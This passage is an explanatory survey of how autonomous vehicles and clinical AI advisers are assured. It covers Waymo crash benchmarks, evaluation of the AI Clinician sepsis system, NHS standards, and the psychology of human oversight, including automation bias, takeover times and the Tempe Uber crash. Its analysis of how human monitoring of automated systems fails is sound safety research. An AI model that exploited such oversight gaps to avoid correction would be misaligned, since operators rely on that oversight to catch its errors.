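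One of the two adjustments that raise Waymo's benchmark corrects for under-reporting. The federal regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even an alleged injury. Waymo therefore increases the human figure for injury crashes by almost half. Without this correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the dispute over under-reporting affects the size of the improvement much more than whether there is one. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, although people probably under-report these as well.

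The other adjustment is for location. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its taxis drive most, which are often dense and relatively dangerous. This is fairer than comparing a taxi in the centre of San Francisco with a commuter in the suburbs, but the benchmark changes when the taxis drive in different places. In the figures Waymo published for the period to March 2026, the benchmark was 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and three months later it was 0.21. The adjustment can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

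Using the wrong unit can also make a driverless fleet appear about twice as dangerous as it is. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi company records only its own cars' mileage, so the fair comparison is with crashed *vehicles* per mile. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

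Even a perfectly measured average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and old cars without automatic braking. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Better equipment in Waymo's cars therefore explains little of its advantage. The comparison doesn't settle whether society should accept beating the average as safe enough.

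The results also apply only to certain roads. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and none of its five cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The 82% reduction is therefore evidence about one operating domain, and a move to freeways or icy roads would need its own argument. The restriction does not make the comparison unfair, since the human figures come from similar streets.

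### Can anyone judge deaths yet?

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, nearly the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it does not claim to have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths. It says it has driven too little for a statistically significant comparison. It also does not report deaths separately but includes them in its "serious injury or death" category, where at most three crashes were fatal. If even one was, the classical test at the 2013 rate would require 435 million miles.

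The 275 million mile target is also wrong for these cars. It is based on the national death rate, which includes motorways, country roads and motorcyclists, and counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved. A proper benchmark would be the rate at which human-driven cars on the same city streets are involved in fatal crashes. Waymo has published such benchmarks for use when it has enough mileage. It has also pooled data from all its software versions, arguing that dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each part. The pooled record is good evidence about the service's history but weaker evidence about the current version.

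The serious-injury result is the closest available substitute. It is strong but sensitive to a handful of cases. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and leaves the severity unknown if it can't get the report before publication. If three of these unclassified crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

### Substitutes for rare deaths

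Minor crashes provide evidence much sooner than deaths. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a car would need only 1.6 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock's report, Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still keep many driverless-car crashes from being fatal.

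The argument assumes that a driverless car's crash is no more likely to kill someone than a human driver's. Waymo's data partly support this, since the reduction is greater for serious injuries than for injuries in general. In 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by more than 1 mile per hour. But suppose a fault made a car drive into a pedestrian at full speed once every 50 million miles. If every such crash was fatal, this fault alone would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the national rate. At the crash rate IIHS found, it would add only one crash to every 64, which nobody would notice in the total.

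Near misses are even more frequent, but harder to define and compare. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. Comparing this with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles cannot show which is safer, because the incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report. The incidents also come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage comes only from California.

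Companies have also published data on "disengagements", in which a human test driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues warn that using these to measure safety is wrong and could be dangerous, since a company could improve its figures by discouraging drivers from intervening. They analysed 528 disengagements over 51 months of Waymo's tests and found that statistical models could forecast the next one reasonably well. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but if an update made the car much more dangerous, they would not reflect the change until the next failure.

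Evidence from operation is more useful when the records distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail either by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even with conservative Bayesian methods. Classifying the failures is difficult because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Engineers have to simulate it.

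Insurance claims don't depend on the police or on a company's definition of a near miss. In the Swiss Re study, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Liability claims also partly reflect who was at fault, whereas Waymo's crash counts include crashes regardless of fault. But claims are recorded only if someone decides to file them, and like minor crashes, they can't reveal a defect that hasn't yet killed anyone.

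Waymo's researchers have tried to study deaths more directly by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating what its car would have done. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the car would prevent many of the deaths that people now cause. They can't show how often it would cause deaths of a kind that human drivers don't, because the sample included only crashes between human drivers.

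## What does medicine contribute, and how are clinical AI systems assured?

Waymo compares its taxis' crash figures with those of drivers who were not part of an experiment, so it has to adjust for location, under-reporting and other differences. Medical researchers avoid most such adjustments by running randomised trials. They assign patients by lot to the new treatment or the usual care, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

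A trial exposes patients to any faults in the treatment, so researchers test in stages before running one. They usually test a clinical AI system on past records first. They then run it in "silent" or "shadow" mode, in which it processes new patients' data but the staff treating those patients don't see the results. Next, a small bedside study tests whether staff can use the system, and then a randomised trial measures whether patients do better. During a trial, researchers record adverse events, meaning any harm to a patient that the treatment might have caused, and stop the trial early if there are too many.

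Good results on past records can be misleading. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on such records but worsened outcomes in real use, at least in some settings. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, detected only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The same review describes a more successful system, TREWS, studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But the clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

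### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors often give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood and too much can damage them, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Experimenting on patients would have been unacceptable, so the program learned from the records of 17,083 American intensive care admissions. It uses 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign a patient to one of 750 states. For each state, it recommends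 one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Training rewarded the program when a patient survived for 90 days and penalized it when a patient died.

The researchers chose survival because easier measures can mislead. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. Many studies still use easier measures. Clinical Trials Arena reports a randomised trial, with 66 physicians and 301 patients, that measured whether feedback from a language model made physicians follow a standard sepsis protocol more closely. Better adherence to the protocol would not show that more patients survived.

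Survival can also be the wrong goal. For some frail patients, sepsis is the natural end of life, and *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) argues that aggressive treatment may only prolong their suffering. If the reward is based on survival alone, these patients' deaths are all scored as failures.

### Judging advice that nobody received

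The researchers tested the AI Clinician on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. On a scale from −100 to +100, the researchers estimated the value of its choices at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' choices at 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations.

None of those doctors had seen the recommendations. To estimate what would have happened if they had followed them, the researchers gave most weight to patients whose treatment matched the AI's choices. Very few patients may match throughout their treatment. Three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, one every four hours. If doctors agreed with the AI on 80% of them, independently each time, only 1.8% of patients would match throughout, and the estimate would depend mostly on about 1,400 of the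 79,073 admissions.

These patients may also be unusual. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored better than the doctors under this method. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the calculation for such a policy keeps only patients who received no drugs, and they are the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it could not have scored well for the same reason. This answers the specific criticism well, but it also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients the calculation keeps.

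The lower mortality among matching patients has a similar weakness. A patient who needed an extreme dose was probably sicker to begin with, and a doctor who saw that a patient was dying may have withheld treatment for reasons missing from the database. The researchers limited the AI to choices that doctors had made fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but in the other 237 the AI had fewer examples to learn from. Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

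### Abrupt changes of dose

A reasonable dose can still be dangerous if it differs too much from the previous one. The body removes half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so cutting the dose sharply can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp increase can push blood pressure too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) studies this hazard in a different reinforcement-learning model that recommends the same two treatments.

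Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers began the analysis with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Having the doctor choose first makes it possible to measure how much the model changes their mind. The team then applied guidewords to the delivery of vasopressors, much as engineers do in a HAZOP. "Omission" meant that the patient received none, and "incorrect" included a sudden change between two doses. They did not use "early", because researchers are still studying whether earlier treatment is better. An engineer without clinical advice could easily have listed early treatment as a hazard.

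The team found 19 possible causes of a sudden change, only five of them in the model's design or training. The others included a kinked drug line, a nurse's arithmetic error and a doctor accepting a bad recommendation.

The team defined a large dose change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doctors had made at least one change this large for 3% of the 2,160 test patients, but the original model would have recommended one for 35%. The team gave the model an extra input, the change from the previous dose, and added a training penalty for changes above the limit. This reduced the figure from 35% to 8%.

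Jia and colleagues conclude that the model now meets their requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". This is generous, because the requirement doesn't define "close" and the model's rate of 8% is almost three times the doctors' rate. The limit also misses a jump from the lowest non-zero of the model's five dose levels to the highest. At the levels' median doses, that is a change of 0.746, just too small to count. The published safety case develops the argument only for this hazard and leaves the others for later.

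### Four dangerous decisions

The AI Clinician itself had no fixed rules to prevent obviously dangerous recommendations, as the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) explains. Clinicians could not tell the engineers the ideal dose for each patient, but they could identify extreme mistakes. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the system and defined four:

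| Dangerous decision | Occasions in the records | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose, despite adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

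The researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each of these dangerous decisions, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 time points in the records, doctors made one 21,489 times. The original AI would have recommended one 20,079 times, and the retrained version 18,929 times, which is 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original AI.

The improvement was probably small partly because the AI makes one recommendation per state, although patients in the same state can have different blood pressures. A penalty also only discourages a bad recommendation, whereas a shield of the kind Imrie and colleagues describe could block it. The team counted these decisions in the training data, but AMLAS requires verification with data the developers have not seen.

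Some of the doctors' "dangerous" decisions were probably right. The patients whose low blood pressure they left untreated tended to be less seriously ill, so the doctors may have judged that it was safe to wait. Other patients were dying, although the researchers had tried to exclude such cases. Doctors may also raise blood pressure deliberately after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. The records rarely contain these reasons, so the comparison with doctors is less informative than the comparison between the two versions of the AI.

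Festor and colleagues also report that safety improved with little loss of performance. The AI's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors' estimated value was 0. Part of the fall is automatic, because the penalties lower the score. But if the scale is the one used in 2018, 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survived, although 19% of the patients in the original development data died within 90 days. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how many lives either version would save.

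### From simulation to the bedside

In the 2025 study, Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctors chose doses, read a recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases where they asked for a senior opinion, the figure for unsafe recommendations was 92%.

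The researchers wrote the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, so doctors might miss more of a real system's subtler errors. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than doctors should meet in practice. If 20 in 1,000 were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones. Some of those 284 interventions would do no harm, because the doctor's preferred dose may also be safe, but together they would remove much of any benefit the system offered.

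Doctors can also improve on bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested another sepsis adviser on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations appeared better than the doctors' decisions overall, but not in complex cases, where doctors most need help. The researchers then gave 228 American physicians complex written cases for which a panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

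| Situation | Optimal decisions |
|---|---|
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Always following that recommendation | 31.8% |

Physicians who received a poor recommendation often chose a slightly different, better treatment. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. Their advantage over physicians without advice could be due to chance, and agreement with a panel does not establish that patients would be more likely to survive. Still, the model's accuracy alone would have been a very poor guide to the quality of the final decisions.

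There is much less bedside evidence for the AI Clinician itself. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* sets out a plan to move from simulation to shadow mode in two NHS trusts, and then to show doctors the recommendations. The next study, XP2, was to run the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. It was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. But AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study's status as "unknown", with a planned completion date of June 2023 and a last update in February 2023. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective.

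About 19% of British sepsis patients die. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, the full trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group.

### An AI system in the ambulance control room

The ASSIST project adapted software from the company Corti for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The software, which Corti had already piloted in Copenhagen, analyses emergency calls to support the person answering them. The project began by studying the workplace instead of the model. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes how the researchers observed and interviewed people to understand where the software would be used. They organised what they learned under six headings: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the physical environment and the external environment.

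Working through these headings reveals hazards that a test on recorded calls could miss. If the software flags a possible cardiac arrest while the call-taker is trying to calm a caller, the call-taker must notice the alert, decide whether to trust it and ask another question without losing the caller's attention. They might miss the alert in a noisy control room, and there may be nobody to give a second opinion if the room is short-staffed. Callers in Wales may also speak differently from those in Copenhagen, or have to wait longer for an ambulance.

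The ASSIST team used the analysis to recommend how the service should use the software. The analysis therefore provides evidence about what safe use requires, but not about whether the software saves lives. Preston and colleagues examined 22 projects on autonomous systems and found that ASSIST was the only one to apply a method for understanding the wider work system.

### English standards for makers and hospitals

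In England, DCB0129 sets safety requirements for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 sets them for the organisations that use it. Both standards require clinical risk management and, as Jia and colleagues note, a safety case. A manufacturer must also appoint a clinical safety officer. For software that recommends doses for sepsis patients, the manufacturer could analyse abrupt dose changes under DCB0129, while a hospital would need to consider under DCB0160 whether its nurses can question a dose at night and whether its records reach the software in time.

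NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the standards to 2009 and the current versions to 2018. Health and care bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" the standards, although guidance for developers calls compliance "legally required". Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind those bodies and their IT suppliers more firmly.

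NHS England launched a review of the digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 in December 2024, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). Eleven focus groups supported keeping the standards mandatory but found that they did not adequately cover AI, interactions between systems or monitoring after installation. They also wanted stricter requirements for riskier products and clearer consequences for ignoring the rules. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the dates of the public consultation as 29 June to 11 September 2026. The next step is a report on the responses and a proposed approach to revision.

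Many clinical AI products must also satisfy the rules for medical devices. In 2024 Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, launched the AI Airlock. In this programme, it works with manufacturers and the health service on real products that are difficult to assess under existing rules. Taking part does not mean a product is approved. The Airlock helps the regulator learn what evidence to ask for, for example on how a manufacturer could detect a decline in performance after installation.

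### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug's formula stays the same during and after a trial, but a developer may want to retrain an AI model several times before 12,000 patients have taken part. Freezing the model would ensure that the trial tests a single version, but it would also leave known faults in place. If the developer updates the model during the trial, the result describes a mixture of versions.

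American law has offered a partial answer since December 2022. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what risks they could create. The maker of a sepsis adviser might get permission to retrain it every year on new patients, provided that it makes no more dangerous recommendations than before. Adding a third drug would normally fall outside such a plan and need a new application. Updates within the plan need no further regulatory review, but the tests it specifies may not reveal whether doctors respond differently to the new version.

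How well an AI adviser works depends more on the hospital than it does for most drugs, because it is affected by how quickly the laboratory reports results, how staff record blood pressure and who is free to act on the advice. A successful trial in four large intensive care units would therefore leave doubts about using the adviser in a small hospital with one doctor on duty at night.

The doctor's response is also part of the treatment, and it is hard to separate from the effect of the software itself. In a drug trial, a placebo can hide from doctors and patients who is receiving the real drug, but a doctor who reads a software recommendation knows it is there. One physician in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues felt as if "someone else was watching over me". If that feeling improves decisions, mediocre advice might do almost as much good as excellent advice, and a trial against ordinary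 care could not distinguish the two.

Randomising individual patients creates another problem, because the same doctor may treat both groups and apply what they learned from the software to patients meant to receive ordinary care. Researchers can randomise whole wards or hospitals instead, but they then need more patients, since those in the same hospital tend to have similar care and outcomes. Jia and colleagues also mention comparing results before and after installation, which is easier to arrange. However, if a hospital hires more nurses in the same year, researchers may attribute improvements to the software that were due to the extra staff.

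## What does psychology say about relying on human oversight?

The safety cases for a treatment adviser and a self-driving car can both claim that a person will notice the system's mistakes and step in. A doctor using the adviser usually has time to think before acting, but a person supervising the car may have two or three seconds. Psychologists have found many reasons to doubt the claim, which is attractive because it seems to cover even errors that the engineers failed to foresee.

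### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated whatever they could and left people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators mostly had to watch the computer and take over when something went wrong. But people who no longer control a plant by hand lose the skill, and taking over requires more skill than usual because the plant is behaving abnormally. They also lack an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators who take over in an emergency have no time to do this.

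Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, according to Bainbridge, who cites experiments by Mackworth from 1950. Psychologists measure this decline in vigilance by asking people to watch for rare signals and comparing their detection rates or reaction times early and late in the session. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing their values. Adding artificial failures would keep operators busier but make them stop trusting the system.

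### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Even an alert person may accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People may fail to act because no alarm has sounded, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Researchers can measure the bias by giving people the same cases with and without the machine's advice and comparing their errors where the advice is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. If people who are right 80% of the time alone copy a machine that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy rises to 95%, but they catch none of the machine's mistakes.

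Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Measuring how often people accept a system's correct and incorrect outputs is more informative than asking them in a questionnaire how much they trust it. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, for example, doctors were far more likely to stop unsafe recommendations than safe ones. Trust should also vary with the conditions. A driver whose car has handled 1,000 motorway junctions has good reason to trust it at the next one, but little reason to trust it at a roundabout in low sun.

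### Supervising a partly automated car

At Level 2 of the SAE scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. The studies measured mental workload with questionnaires, heart rate, brain activity and a task in which drivers responded to a signal every three to five seconds.

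On average, automation made no significant difference to drivers' workload, but drivers using it were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as texting. A developer therefore can't support an oversight claim just by showing that drivers are not overloaded. In one of the studies, 48 people drove a simulator for an hour, and their reactions were slower with automation only after 40 minutes, so a shorter test would have missed the effect.

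### How quickly can a driver take over?

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a warning or critical event and the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. The studies reported 520 average times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

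| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Having one's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Hearing a warning instead of only seeing one | −1.41 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible warnings come from five or fewer studies each. At 20 metres per second, holding a device adds 27 metres to the distance a car travels before the driver responds. The last row shows that people take longer when the situation allows it, so a slow takeover doesn't always mean the driver couldn't have acted faster.

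A safety case should not rely on the average time drivers take to resume control. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) point out that a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. They cite an experiment in which young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data like these, more than four in ten drivers would exceed the average and one in 100 would need over seven seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. The buffer can't be too long, because drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm.

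A driver who takes over quickly from an automated car can still drive poorly. In a review of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and less steady lane-keeping, according to a summary by the Greek road safety observatory NRSO.

Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' studies used simulators. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch on average.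 A safety case must therefore allow time for the driver's action to take effect. These results do not prove that the handover itself was dangerous, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the car brakes hard enough. The data also exclude drivers who never took over, who matter most for a claim about human oversight.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

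| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
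| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software begins a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
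| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators often encountered them and the company trained operators to watch for them.

Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software suppressed hard braking for one second in an emergency. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not just to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator instead, but the car did not warn her when the suppression began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, whereas the fastest of Zhang and colleagues' 520 average takeover times was 0.69 seconds.

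The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the braking system couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

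The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Even if all 73 trips had been uneventful, the zero-failure calculation would give 95% confidence only that dangerous failures occurred on fewer than about one trip in 24. 73 trips probably feel like much stronger evidence to the person in the seat. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make human oversight less reliable.

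Uber had removed another safeguard about five months earlier, when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. This let it run more cars, but the remaining operator now had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Managers rarely checked the in-car videos of operators. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, which suggests that the problem went well beyond one person. The company had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

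The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. How much blame the operator should bear is partly a legal question.

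### How to write a human-oversight claim

"The operator will intervene if the software fails" is too vague to test. A useful claim states who must detect which problem, what they must do, how many seconds they have and how often they must succeed.

A hypothetical test car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a pedestrian in the road. In an emergency it can brake at 7 metres per second squared and stop in 29 metres. It normally brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, so it begins to slow 67 metres away. Until then, the operator can't tell from the car's behaviour that anything is wrong. That leaves the operator 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to take over. Zhang and colleagues' average takeover time for urgent situations is 2.25 seconds, so the claim fails because even an average driver would brake too late.

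Driving more slowly is not enough. At 25 mph, both braking distances are shorter and the operator has only 1.1 seconds. The developer could instead require the car to start slowing at least 50 metres from a pedestrian, and tell the operator to brake if it doesn't. At 25 mph, an emergency stop takes 9 metres, so the operator has 3.7 seconds, or 3.4 if the brakes need about a quarter of a second to reach full force. The claim could then read:

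| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | A trained operator in the driver's seat, with no other task and a break every two hours |
| Must detect | A pedestrian in the road 50 metres ahead while the car is not slowing |
| Must do | Brake fully within 3.4 seconds |
| How often | In at least 95% of cases |
| Where | Dry, lit urban roads, at up to 25 mph |
| Evidence | Braking tests, surprise trials on a track throughout the shift, and recordings of where operators look on the road |

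If 59 independent surprise trials produced no late responses, the zero-failure calculation would give 95% confidence that operators respond in time in at least 95% of cases. A 99% target would require about 300 trials. Each operator should take part in only one trial, because people respond about a second faster the second time. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 operators, too few for the 99% target. The trials must also test whether operators can judge a distance of 50 metres by eye.

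If the software fails to slow for one pedestrian in 10,000 and the operator misses 5% of such failures, the pair would fail once in 200,000 encounters, assuming the two failures are independent. But darkness or glare could hide the pedestrian from both the camera and the operator, so the trials should concentrate on conditions in which the software is likely to fail. The claim for a clinical adviser could take the same form, with a dangerous dose to detect and a limit of minutes instead of seconds.

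### Can the human safeguard be strengthened?

After the crash in Tempe, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and alerted a supervisor. If a chime had sounded after three seconds in that crash, the operator would have had about two seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. But monitoring can fail. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns two cars using Ford's BlueCruise system that hit stationary vehicles. CNN (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered, and that the monitoring had missed glances away from the road. Eye tracking also can't establish that a driver has understood what they are looking at.

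An audible or vibrating warning can save more than a second, but only if the system detects that it needs help. In the Tempe crash, the software detected the emergency too late. Bainbridge also asks who will notice when the alarm system has failed.

Training with practice takeovers makes operators faster at taking control, but it did not prevent the Tempe crash, even though the operator had completed a three-week course that included pedestrians crossing unexpectedly. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may require the most operator training, because operators get so little practice at work.

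**Remote assistance.** A remote assistant tells a car what it may do, such as pass a parked lorry, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes over a video link. At 20 metres per second, a car being driven remotely would travel 10 metres during a half-second delay on that link. Remote help is therefore easier to justify when the car can stop safely and wait, which gives the assistant time to understand the scene. The safety case must also cover demand for help. Suppose 100 cars each need two minutes of help an hour. Five assistants could normally cope, but if a power cut darkened the traffic lights and every car needed help at once, the last would wait 38 minutes.

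**Removing the human from the safety argument.** Bainbridge concludes that failures which develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, and that a plant should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For a car, this means showing that the automatic safeguards are sufficient without human help. A person may still intervene, but the safety case does not rely on it. This is the most convincing option for sudden emergencies, although it requires much stronger evidence about the software, sensors and brakes.

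### How other road users respond

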